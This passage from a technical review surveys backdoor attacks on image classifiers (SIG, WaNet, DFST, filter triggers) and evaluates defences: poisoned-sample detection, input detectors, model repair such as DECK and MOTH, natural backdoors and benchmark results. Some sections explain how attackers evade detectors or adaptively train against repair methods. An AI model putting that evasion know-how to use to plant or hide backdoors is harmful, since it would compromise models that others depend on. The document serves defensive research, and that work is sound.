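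Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tested activation clustering in *RPP*, a paper on detecting poisoned samples. On balanced data, the method found 78.9% of SIG's poisoned images but only 23.1% of WaNet's, and wrongly flagged between 10% and 11% of clean images in both cases.

### The Siena method: clustering by density

Guo, Tondi and Barni work at the University of Siena. Their own method, CCA-UD, does not use the size of a group as evidence.

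The method first compresses the features of each class to two dimensions and runs DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. A point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a set distance of it. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, so a varied clean class can split into several.

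The method then asks what each cluster would do to other images. It returns to the full set of features and computes

β = r − c

where r is the average of the cluster's features and c is the average for a few images of the same class that the defender knows to be clean. In a clean cluster, β is only ordinary variation. In a poisoned one, it should contain the trigger's features. The defender adds β to the features of clean images from all the other classes and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspect class. If the share is high enough, the whole cluster is poisoned. "High enough" can be very low: in the CIFAR-10 tests, the threshold was only 2%.

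Because c comes from separate clean images, the test should in principle work even on an entirely poisoned class, but the experiments poisoned at most 55% of a class. With 5% to 55% of the class poisoned, the method found at least 91% of the images with the ramp and at least 94% of those with the sine wave. On average, it wrongly flagged 5.0% of the clean images in the target class for the ramp and 5.8% for the sine wave.

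These are strong results, but the sine-wave test does not quite match SIG because the attacker changed the labels, which puts images of fifteen other signs into the target class. A separate test on pictures of clothing kept the correct labels, but its trigger was a ramp of strength 256, which spans the whole brightness range and is far from faint. In that test, the method found every poisoned image, with 5.3% false alarms. Guo and colleagues also counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%, which SIG with correct labels seldom reached on traffic signs. It is therefore still unknown how well the method finds a faint sine wave that has produced a weak backdoor.

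The method also worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10, including its noise images. Its AUC was close to 1 at all five poisoning rates, from about 10% to 45% of the target class. Activation clustering did well only at the higher rates.

### Denoising and UltraClean

Smoothing an image can erase some triggers, which may change the network's prediction. Cluster impurity, an older method in the Siena comparison, replaces each pixel with the average of a 5 by 5 block and checks whether the predicted labels change. On a 28-pixel-wide image, one cycle of SIG's six-cycle wave is 4.7 pixels wide, so the averaging nearly cancels it, reducing a wave of strength 20 to about 1.4 levels. The method's AUC was 0.958 on the sine wave but 0.178 on the ramp, a slow gradient that averaging barely changes. It also did not work well on WaNet, because averaging does not undo a warp.

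Cluster impurity worked against the sine wave attack only because the poisoned images had false labels. If the stripes are removed from a correctly labelled stop sign, the network still classifies it as a stop sign.

UltraClean looks for smaller changes. Zhao and Lao make two denoised copies of each training image, one with a median filter and one with non-local means, which averages similar-looking parts of the picture. They run all three versions through a network trained on the suspect data and compute

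s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where v, v₁ and v₂ are the lists of class probabilities for the original and the two copies, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. The defender deletes a fixed share of the images, those with the highest s, and retrains.

In the SIG experiment, 148 of 4,772 traffic-sign images were poisoned, all in one class, and the attack was tested with a wave of strength 80. The defender did not know the target class.

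| Share of training set deleted | Poisoned images deleted | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.53% | 95.49% |
| 10% | 9.45% | 40.08% | 96.52% |
| 20% | 25.00% | 10.69% | 93.40% |
| 30% | 39.86% | 1.91% | 88.54% |

Zhao and Lao treat the fall in the ASR as evidence that the method works. The second column is less encouraging. Deleting 30% of the images at random would remove about 30% of the poisoned ones, and UltraClean did only ten points better. At the 10% setting, it did no better than chance. Of the roughly 1,430 images it deleted at the highest setting, about 1,370 were clean. The backdoor nearly disappeared, but SIG is a fragile attack, and the experiment has no comparison with random deletion, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from choosing the right images.

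Zhao and Lao also tested a defender who already knows the target class. Over the ten target classes where SIG worked best, UltraClean found 58% of the poisoned images on average, compared with 48% for spectral signatures. If both followed the usual rule of deleting 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, they deleted 45% of the class, so spectral signatures did only slightly better than deleting images at random.

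UltraClean can detect some whole-image triggers. On CIFAR-10 with false labels, it caught 97.4% of images blended with a faint cartoon picture. It may be weak against SIG because SIG's wave is too smooth for its denoising filters to remove.

The paper has no results for WaNet. Zhao and Lao class WaNet as an attack on the model rather than the data, which puts it outside their threat model. However, they list DFST among the data attacks.

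### Frequency analysis

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and in photographs the low frequencies are much stronger than the high ones. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that many triggers add unusually strong high frequencies in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, the original frequency-domain study of backdoors. A patch adds them through its sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture adds them by making neighbouring pixels differ more.

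One detector needs neither the model nor the trigger. It converts each image with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, and passes the result to a small classifier trained on clean images and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures. The average detection rate was 98.5%. Half of the test images were clean, so the published accuracies imply false alarm rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB.

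The study did not test SIG, WaNet, photo filters or DFST, but the mathematics gives some idea of how well detection would work on them.

SIG's energy is concentrated around a single frequency. With a signal of six cycles across 32 pixels, about 87% of the energy falls at positions 11 to 13 on a horizontal frequency scale from 0 to 31. A detector trained on high-frequency traces could miss this clear peak because it isn't at a high frequency.

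The detector looks for too much high-frequency content, but a WaNet image should have too little because the warp interpolates between neighbouring pixels. Shifting a row of pixels by 0.29 of a pixel replaces each value with 71% of itself plus 29% of its neighbour. A pattern that alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel then keeps only 42% of its strength (0.71 − 0.29), while patterns that vary gradually hardly change.

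A linear colour filter leaves even fewer traces because, apart from clipping, it only rescales and mixes the frequencies already in the three colour channels. DFST may be the easiest of the four to detect by frequency analysis because it uses an image generator. These generators often enlarge small internal maps to full size, which leaves high-frequency traces. Zeng and colleagues detected 100% of face images altered by a different generative network.

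The closest available evidence for SIG and WaNet is a test of the frequency detector on a trigger designed to evade it by avoiding high frequencies. The detection rate on GTSRB fell to 55.31%. Training the detector on that trigger raised the rate to 85.53%, so the frequency approach can learn to detect smooth triggers if the defender includes them in training.

In a later reply, Zhao and Lao write that the 2021 study showed the detector to be ineffective against clean-label attacks. The study did not test the detector against such attacks. The detector may still be ineffective against SIG, but nobody in this exchange measured that.

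### Subtracting what clean images can explain

The most recent of these training-data filters is from November 2026. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start from the problem that images of one class differ for many innocent reasons, which can hide the trigger's effect. For each suspect image with features h, their method finds the mixture of clean reference images from the same class that comes closest to it, and keeps what is left:

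r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

The hⱼ are the features of the references, and the weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. The default is 30 references per class.

A clean image can also have a large remainder if the references include nothing like it, so the method checks for a shift that many images in a class share. It flags a class if this shift is much stronger than in the other classes, then scores each image in that class by how far its remainder extends in the direction of the shift. The threshold comes from the clean references.

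The method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones, averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 that included SIG and WaNet. These averages imply a detection rate above 94% for every attack, but the false alarm rate for a single attack could have been almost 24%. The results on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, include WaNet but not SIG, which did not reach the 80% ASR that Yang and colleagues required.

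The method assumes a single target class. An all-to-all WaNet attack would spread poisoned images over every class, and possibly no class would stand out.

### Checking inputs one at a time

An input detector has only one image, not a whole class to compare, so it usually alters that image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. STRIP blends other images into it, but this failed to detect WaNet and, in Zhao and Lao's tests, SIG. SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies the pixel values and flags images whose predicted label stays the same.

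On balanced data, Lin and colleagues found that SCALE-UP detected 98.8% of SIG images with a false alarm rate of 32.3%, and 84.2% of WaNet images with a false alarm rate of 19.9%. These false alarm rates are hard to accept in practice. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs carried the WaNet trigger, SCALE-UP would detect about 84 of them and reject nearly 20,000 clean images.

SCALE-UP raises more false alarms when some classes have many more images than others. With a patch trigger on handwritten digits, its false alarm rate rose from 17.5% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest to 84.3% when it was a hundred times the size.

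Their own method, RPP, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the largest change in any class probability:

ΔP = average of max |p(x) − p(x + noise)|

If noise lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.60 and changes no other class by more, that run contributes 0.30 to ΔP. Noise should change a backdoored prediction less, so a low ΔP is suspicious. The defender sets the threshold using clean images, which gives some control over the false alarm rate. Lin and colleagues present RPP as a filter for training data, but it needs only one image and the model's output probabilities, so it could also check inputs. It depends on the trigger surviving the noise, which is more likely with a bold patch than with a quarter-pixel warp.

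### Missing tests on photo filters and DFST

None of the experiments described so far in this section included a photo filter or DFST. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested the Nashville filter, but on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Cleaning the training data reduced the ASR from 78.7% to 9.6% for Nashville and from 83.8% to 0.5% for WaNet. SIG's ASR after cleaning was 0.2%. With CLIP+NN, a variant of the training, Nashville's ASR fell to 0.3%.

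For DFST, the evidence is only indirect. Tajalli and colleagues found a distinct cluster in the model's features, which a clustering filter needs, but the cluster helps only a defender who has the poisoned training images.

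## Removing whole-image backdoors from a trained model

A buyer who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but training a new one may cost too much or need data the buyer does not have. Repair methods try to remove the backdoor using a small set of clean images, without knowing the trigger. Ordinary training leaves weaknesses much like backdoors in models nobody has attacked, which is a problem for both repair methods and scanners.

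### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a trigger-like change that fools a normally trained model. The 2024 conference paper *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues) searched for them in 40 image classifiers and 14 language models from trusted sources. It found 315, with at least one in every model. The study's 2022 preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues), gives the same total but counts 56 models.

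The search used trigger forms from known attacks. For each form, an optimiser looked for settings that made the classifier assign a chosen label to clean images. A trigger counted only if it changed the image no more than the original attack did. The table gives average success rates on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the best result for each.

| Trigger form | Limit on the change | Average success rate |
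|---|---|---|
| Patch | Number of altered pixels | 88.3% |
| SIG | Largest change to any pixel | 68.7% |
| Filter | Distance in feature space | 68.0% |
| DFST | Distance in feature space | 89.8% |
| WaNet | Squared pixel distance | 31.5% |

These rates include test images that already belong to the target class, about a tenth of the total. Without them, the WaNet figure could be as low as 24%. The study concludes that natural WaNet backdoors do not occur, because real scenes do not contain the twisted lines that a warp produces.

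The training data seems to be the main cause. Most triggers built on three CIFAR-10 networks still worked on more than 70% of images when used on networks of other designs, apparently because networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts.

In the DECK paper, Tao and colleagues describe an ImageNet classifier that had not been attacked. Shifting the colours of the validation set's fish images made it classify 96% of them as birds, although a person would still see fish. The new colours resembled those in the bird pictures, so the model had probably learned to associate them with the bird label.

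This causes false alarms because a natural backdoor is the kind of change that trigger inversion searches for. The distance a change moves pictures in feature space does not separate natural backdoors from injected ones. The colour shift moved the fish pictures about as far as the Gotham and Nashville filters moved pictures in two models with injected backdoors, and sometimes less far.

According to *EX-RAY* (2021), scanners can produce hundreds of false positives on models from rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition. To reduce these, the paper compares the features a trigger uses with those that distinguish the two classes involved. If they match, the trigger is probably natural. This check removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives but increased false negatives by up to 30%.

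An attacker can exploit a natural backdoor as well as a planted one, so some repair methods try to remove both without distinguishing between them.

### Class distance

*Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu et al., 2022) describes the weakness in terms of class distance, the size of the change needed to make the model classify most images of one class as another. A backdoor makes this distance unusually small for some pair of classes.

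The distances are often counterintuitive. In one normally trained ImageNet model, a patch of about 14 by 14 pixels turned more than 90% of turtles into birds, while turning dogs into cats took a larger patch. Distance also depends on direction. In a CIFAR-10 model, the average trigger size between airplanes and ships was 33 one way and 41 the other.

That paper measures the change by the size of a patch. DECK measures it in feature space:

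d(i → j) = min over g of average [ MSE(E(g(x)), E(x)) ]

Here x is an image of class i, E is a fixed network trained on ImageNet, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of features. The minimum is over trigger functions g that make the model assign at least 90% of the images to class j. Tao and colleagues ran three searches on 100 images each and kept the smallest result. The true distance may be smaller, since a search can miss the best trigger.

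For one fish picture, the distance to "bird" was 19.97 in the ordinary model and 36.24 in an adversarially trained one. After DECK retrained the ordinary model, the distance rose to 61.57.

### How DECK generates and removes triggers

DECK finds changes that make the model classify images of one class as another, applies them to clean images, and retrains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. DFST's detoxification works similarly, but its image-altering network is too simple to reproduce the full trigger. DECK's network is meant to reproduce many kinds of whole-image triggers.

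The image passes through four stages:

1. A normalisation layer adjusts each colour channel.
2. A fixed encoder, taken from the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet, turns the image into feature maps.
3. A transformation layer divides these maps into a grid of regions and applies a separate convolution to each region.
4. A decoder turns the altered features back into an image.

The normalisation layer computes

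x′ = (x − μ)/σ · s + m

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel in that image. The values m and s are the new mean and standard deviation, which the search learns and applies to every image. If a red channel has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, and the learned values are 120 and 50, a red value of 240 becomes 170. This layer can therefore shift the colours of a whole picture without help from the other stages.

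The separate convolutions handle triggers whose effect varies across the image. A single convolution would alter the whole image in the same way, so it could not reproduce the Toaster filter, which gives the centre a warm tint and changes the edges differently. With one convolution per region, the search can learn different changes for the centre and the corners.

Tao and colleagues trained the decoder once, on ImageNet, and reused it for every model they repaired. The encoder keeps only the largest value from each block of four, and the decoder's main difficulty is filling in the other three. Filling them with zeros or copies creates fixed relationships between neighbouring values, so DECK uses random values instead. On one CIFAR-10 network, random values increased class distance by 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for zeros and 3.5% for copies.

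The search for a trigger adjusts the first and third stages to minimise

L = L_CE + α(0.001 · L_content + 100 · L_SSIM + 0.05 · L_smooth + L_norm)

The weight α changes during the search to balance misclassification against image quality. The terms have these jobs:

- L_CE is low when the model gives the altered image the chosen label.
- L_content is the squared difference between the encoder's features for the original and altered images. It keeps the trigger small by DECK's own measure of distance.
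- L_SSIM keeps the structure of the picture recognisable.
- L_smooth compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours, which discourages abrupt changes.
- L_norm keeps the learned means and standard deviations close to those of ordinary images.

The printed formula sets L_SSIM equal to the similarity score. Minimising it would make the images less alike, so the working version presumably uses 1 − SSIM or a negative sign. Removing this term cut the gain in class distance on the test network from 52.7% to 27.9%. Removing L_norm instead cut the gain to 32.4%, and the other two image-quality terms had smaller effects.

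Retraining changes the model's weaknesses, so DECK keeps generating new triggers during retraining. It focuses on the class pairs with the largest predicted increase in distance, using the schedule from the 2022 class-distance paper.

DECK raised the average class distance of nine normally trained models by 61% and lowered their clean accuracy by about one percentage point. The distance was measured with the same kind of trigger the models had just trained on, which favours DECK. When Tao and colleagues measured two of the models with a filter-based search instead, the distance had risen by 20% and 148%, so the hardening carries over to another kind of trigger, though by very different amounts.

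### Seven other ways to repair a model

Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean images at a low learning rate. These images do not contain the trigger, so the model can keep the backdoor while still classifying them correctly.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, then trains the original to produce internal features more like the copy's.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) changes the weights of neurons in the direction that most increases the error on clean images. It then removes the neurons most sensitive to these changes, on the assumption that they carry the backdoor.

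MOTH, the method from the 2022 class-distance paper, generates the smallest patches that make the model classify images of class A as B and images of class B as A. It then trains the model on both kinds of patched image with their correct labels. Handling both directions together stops the boundary between the classes from shifting back and forth. On one CIFAR-10 network, MOTH increased patch-based class distance by 109%, compared with 79% when it handled the directions separately.

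The comparison also includes ABS, used as a repair tool. It recovers a filter-like trigger from the model and then trains the model to ignore it. The other two methods are fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which searches for a better model along a curve of weights between the backdoored model and a fine-tuned copy.

### Results with 5% of the training data

Every method received 5% of the original training set, which is 2,400 images for the paper's CIFAR-10 split and 250 for STL-10, a smaller dataset of everyday objects. The comparison also includes SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs.

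The table gives each ASR before and after repair, in percent. The DFST row is an average over eight models, four for CIFAR-10 and four for STL-10.

| Backdoor | Before | NAD | ANP | ABS | MOTH | Fine-pruning | MCR | DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.55 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 0.62 | 2.09 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.94 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 63.40 | 10.47 | 0.30 |
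| WaNet, CelebA | 99.08 | 15.34 | 14.22 | 21.69 | 8.91 | 18.07 | 16.21 | 8.12 |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 93.30 | 9.44 | 37.44 | 85.29 | 17.72 | 76.29 | 16.63 | 3.97 |
| SIG, SVHN | 92.46 | 0.68 | 20.91 | 55.02 | 0.69 | 23.49 | 45.16 | 0.46 |
| DFST, average | 97.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 59.3 | 57.3 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 7.5 |

Fine-tuning left WaNet with an ASR of 80.71% on the CIFAR-10 model, but every stronger method removed it easily. The tests used models that Nguyen and Tran had released, so the results contradict their claim that no existing algorithm could mitigate the attack. Fine-pruning had failed when Nguyen and Tran tested it without its retraining step. In these tests it worked on CIFAR-10 but left an ASR of 63.40% on GTSRB.

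The higher rates on CelebA do not necessarily mean that much of the backdoor remained, because a classifier with 79% accuracy makes many ordinary mistakes, some of which match the target label. The ASR of an unattacked model on the same warped images would show how far below 8% a repair could be expected to bring the ASR, but the paper does not report it.

ABS does poorly on SIG because retraining a model to ignore the wrong change does not remove the backdoor. ABS recovers one linear colour rule for the whole image, whereas SIG's stripes change from column to column. On a SIG model, the trigger ABS recovered worked on only 39% of images, compared with 97% for DECK's.

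DECK's trigger did not closely match the stripes either. The mean squared error between its images and the real SIG images was 1,073, compared with 1,480 for ABS. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, the clean images would have an error of only about 200, because the wave had a strength of 20. Tao and colleagues take DECK's lower error as evidence that it simulates the attack better than ABS. The success rates are stronger evidence. DECK found a different change that activated the same backdoor, and that was enough to remove it.

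The SIG model for CIFAR-10 may also have been unusual. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 8% of the target class, but the model's clean accuracy was 83.4%, about eight points below an unattacked network of the same design. BackdoorBench reported a similar loss after altering the whole target class. A rate of 8% of the whole training set, or 80% of the target class, would fit the low accuracy better, although the SVHN model showed no such loss.

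DFST resisted every method except DECK. Fine-tuning is not in the table, but the paper's overall averages imply that it left a mean ASR above two thirds. Even DECK left ASRs of 12% to 14% on three of the eight models, which is too high to consider them fully repaired.

In the DECK paper's main result, DECK lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 99.06% to 1.94%. The average covers 50 models, 34 of which carry filter backdoors, on which DECK did especially well. Weighting each attack equally would put the average at about 3.0%, and DECK would still be well ahead of competing methods.

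A low ASR is also not enough if the repair damages the model. In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues combine the two in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A perfect repair has a fidelity of 1. On the CIFAR-10 WaNet model, DECK lowered clean accuracy from 94.15% to 91.12%, which gives a fidelity of 0.96. MCR left a slightly higher ASR but kept 93.29% accuracy, so it scores 0.97. On a VGG13 network with a DFST backdoor and three rounds of detoxification, DECK scores 0.92 and MCR scores 0.11.

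Reese and colleagues also describe newer repair methods, such as SEAM. It retrains the model on randomly labelled clean images until both its normal performance and the backdoor are gone, then restores normal performance by training on correctly labelled images. They still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may survive a repair that appears to have worked.

### Repairing 34 filter models from TrojAI

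For the filter attack, Tao and colleagues randomly chose 34 backdoored models from the fourth TrojAI round. The models' makers had used adversarial training and random image changes, which can make backdoors harder to remove. Each backdoor worked on only one class.

| Method | Models repaired, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ANP | 15 |
| ABS | 15 |
| Fine-tuning | 17 |
| NAD | 21 |
| MOTH | 28 |
| DECK | 34 |

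DECK reduced the average ASR to 0.55%. ANP cost 1.16 points of clean accuracy on average, and the other methods less than 0.3.

ABS repaired fewer models than plain fine-tuning, although it was designed to handle filters. This is probably because the backdoors were specific to one class, so ABS may have recovered a trigger for the wrong pair of classes and trained the model to ignore that trigger instead. Tao and colleagues suggest that ANP could not identify which neurons to remove because adversarial training had made individual neurons less sensitive to the trigger.

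MOTH's result shows that training against patches gives some protection against filters. In its own paper, MOTH removed all 59 polygon backdoors it was tested on, which were also from the fourth round. It missed six filter backdoors, which suggests that how closely the generated triggers match the attacker's trigger still matters.

### Hardening clean models to prevent false alarms

Hardening should also reduce false alarms, because it makes natural backdoors larger and easier to distinguish from planted ones. In the fourth TrojAI round, the leading team's scanner wrongly flagged 14 clean models. Tao and colleagues hardened those 14 with DECK and ran the scanner again. It flagged none of them and still found all the backdoored models it had found before.

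The second half of that result is not very informative, because the backdoored models had not changed. A buyer also cannot harden only the clean models, because the buyer runs the scan to find out which models are clean. Hardening every model before the scan would remove many real backdoors along with the natural ones. That may suit someone who only wants a safe model, but it would destroy evidence of an attack.

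The approach makes more sense for publishers. Tao and colleagues propose that publishers harden models before release, so that a backdoor planted later creates an unusually small class distance that a scanner can spot. The test on 14 models does not cover backdoors planted after hardening.

In an earlier test with MOTH, Tao and colleagues reduced the leading scanner's false alarms from 32 to 6. The papers do not explain why this test started with 32 false alarms and the other with 14 in the same round. One of the remaining six came from a model that had to distinguish two traffic signs differing by a single arrow. MOTH more than doubled the distance between them, from 1,842 to 3,964, but this was still below the size of a planted trigger in the comparison, 4,215. Even after hardening, some classes are too alike for distance to separate a natural backdoor from a planted one.

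The 2024 study found that fine-pruning, ANP and NAD, which were designed to repair planted backdoors, hardly removed natural ones. This makes sense because natural backdoors come from training on clean data. Tao and colleagues had more success when they hardened a CIFAR-10 model with feature-space triggers. The success rate of natural filter triggers fell from 47.6% to 0%, and that of natural DFST triggers from 89.9% to 35.8%. Hardening with patches reduced them only to 35.9% and 73.3%.

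### An attacker who expects DECK

An attacker who knows a buyer will use DECK can try to plant a backdoor that survives it. Tao and colleagues simulated this with a ResNet20 network and CIFAR-10 by optimising a trigger while applying DECK during the poisoning. An unattacked ResNet20 had 91.5% accuracy.

| Poisoning rate | Accuracy before the buyer's repair | ASR before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
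|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.6% | 60.4% | 83.9% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 67.9% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 4.4% |

The attack worked badly even before the buyer repaired the model. Poisoning tends to shorten the distance to the target class while DECK lengthens it, and this conflict reduced both accuracy and ASR. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 would probably reject either model.

This is encouraging but covers only one strategy. The attacker optimised a pattern with a small squared pixel change, a kind of trigger that DECK can imitate fairly well. A more dangerous attacker might look for a trigger that the encoder and decoder cannot reproduce. Because DECK's code and design are public, the attacker could search for one directly, much as DFST trains against the kind of search that ABS uses.

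### Why DFST is harder to remove than WaNet

WaNet's trigger is the hardest of the four to see, but most methods removed its backdoor easily. DFST changes the image far more, and its backdoor survived almost every method. Removal depends on how the model detects the trigger and whether the repair method can find or disrupt that mechanism, rather than on how visible the trigger is.

Tao and colleagues argue that DFST resists removal because detoxification reduces the number of compromised neurons. This would particularly hinder ANP and fine-pruning, which have to pick out individual neurons. If detoxification were the whole explanation, more of it should make the backdoor harder to remove, but the CIFAR-10 results (again ASR in percent after repair) do not show this consistently.

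| Network | Rounds of detoxification | NAD | ANP | ABS | Fine-pruning | MCR | DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 1 | 60.4 | 20.7 | 84.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 14.2 |
| ResNet32 | 3 | 17.3 | 90.1 | 37.8 | 47.4 | 60.8 | 12.2 |
| VGG13 | 1 | 24.6 | 89.6 | 33.8 | 51.1 | 90.3 | 2.0 |
| VGG13 | 3 | 55.3 | 96.1 | 66.7 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 5.7 |

Two further rounds of detoxification made the backdoor harder to remove with every method except MCR on VGG13, but easier with every method except ANP on ResNet32. Each row is a single model, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The comparison also omits DFST without detoxification, which would have shown how much of the resistance comes from the style itself.

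Natural backdoors, which exist in normally trained models, may be another reason DFST is harder to remove than WaNet. Normally trained CIFAR-10 models are already vulnerable to small changes of style, but much less so to warps. The colours and textures that DFST alters also help a model classify ordinary pictures, so retraining on clean images would do little to reduce the model's reliance on them. Sensitivity to one particular warp doesn't help with classification, so a model can lose it without becoming less accurate. This would also explain why SIG was harder to remove than WaNet but easier than DFST, since its type of trigger had a success rate between the other two on clean models. No experiment has tested this explanation.

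DECK's success against DFST is qualified by its developers' unusual familiarity with the attack. Three of the four people who created DFST also worked on DECK, which makes a faithful reproduction of the attack likely. DECK's developers also used a DFST model trained on GTSRB to compare decoder designs and show that theirs reproduced the backdoor's internal features best. The final tests used other datasets, but the older repair methods were developed without this familiarity with DFST.

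## How the results hold up across datasets, models and attack settings

Researchers usually test backdoor defences on small images and a few familiar attacks. In *SoK*, a November 2025 review, Abad, Krček and colleagues examined 183 papers on defences to find out how common this is. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences on AI and security.

According to the review's introduction, more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. According to its conclusion, 73% were tested only on those two datasets. This much stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the review's finding that most papers used three datasets. About 20% of the papers included ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

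The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended. SIG was also in the top five (the review dates it to 2021, but the correct year is 2019). Most triggers were fixed and visible, and the review mentions only one that varied with the image. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to evade it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. By the review's count, then, the introduction is wrong to claim that researchers almost never run such tests. Still, about four papers in ten had no such test, and DFST's success against ABS shows how much an adaptive attack can change the result.

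### WaNet on other datasets and networks

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences against five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a computed pattern as its trigger. They varied the dataset and the network, and poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training set. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows how well WaNet worked without any defence, with BadNets for comparison. The figures are percentages, apparently averaged over the four poisoning rates. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

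| Images | Network | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, WaNet | ASR, WaNet | ASR, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 99.1 | 76.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 56.4 | 99.9 |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 100 |
| MNIST | ViT-B/16 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 54.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 79.1 | 69.0 | 45.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.9 | 67.1 | 47.9 | 97.4 |
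| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 72.4 | 51.7 | 34.2 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 45.5 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | DenseNet-121 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 49.0 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | VGG-19 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 49.1 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 47.9 | 79.9 |

Except on two of the MNIST networks, WaNet's success rates are far below the 99.55% that Nguyen and Tran reported on CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 10% of the data and controlled the training. An average near 50% could mean either that the attack worked on half the images at every poisoning rate, or that it worked almost perfectly at 5% and 20% and hardly at all at the two lower rates.

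WaNet also reduced clean accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, which a buyer might well notice. But on ImageNet, the ResNet-18 with the WaNet backdoor was six points more accurate than the one trained on clean data, so not every difference in the table comes from the attack.

The choice of network also mattered, but its effect varied by dataset. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that WaNet and two similar attacks generally worked less well on VGG-19 than on networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. They suggest that these connections amplify the backdoor's signal. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, but on MNIST, WaNet worked much better on VGG-19 than on ResNet-18.

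When an attack starts with a lower ASR, the same ASR after a defence represents a smaller reduction. A defence that leaves an ASR of 20% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 has removed 79% of the BadNets attack's success but only 58% of WaNet's.

With defences in place, the type of trigger made little difference on MNIST. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, and NAD both reduced the ASR to between 10% and 18%, while clean accuracy stayed above about 92%. Much of the remaining ASR may come from images of the target class, if the calculation included them.

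### NAD and Metasift change places

The best defence differed between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has larger images. Metasift, which picks out a part of the training set that is probably clean, did badly on CIFAR-100 and very well on ImageNet. NAD did the reverse. The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over networks and attacks. It also includes I-BAU, which searches for changes that mislead the model and trains it to ignore them.

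| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |

The backdoor had little to do with either failure. With no poisoned images, Metasift's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still only 12.6%, and NAD's on ImageNet was 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes. NAD's ASR was also 50% without an attack. A network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, so the 50% average may come from a mixture of the two.

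Metasift also worked against WaNet on ImageNet, keeping the ASR at or below 0.7%. But it needs the training data, while NAD needs only the finished model and some clean images, so a buyer without that data cannot switch to Metasift if NAD fails.

I-BAU's ASR of 4.4% on ImageNet looks like a good repair until one sees that the model can no longer classify anything. Combined scores can hide such damage too. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate:

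DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A method that changes nothing scores 0.5. A method that reduces the ASR from 100% to 0% but also reduces clean accuracy from 70% to 0% scores 0.65, even though it leaves the model useless. The fidelity score from the TrojAI report would give the second method 0, because it multiplies the two parts instead of subtracting one from the other.

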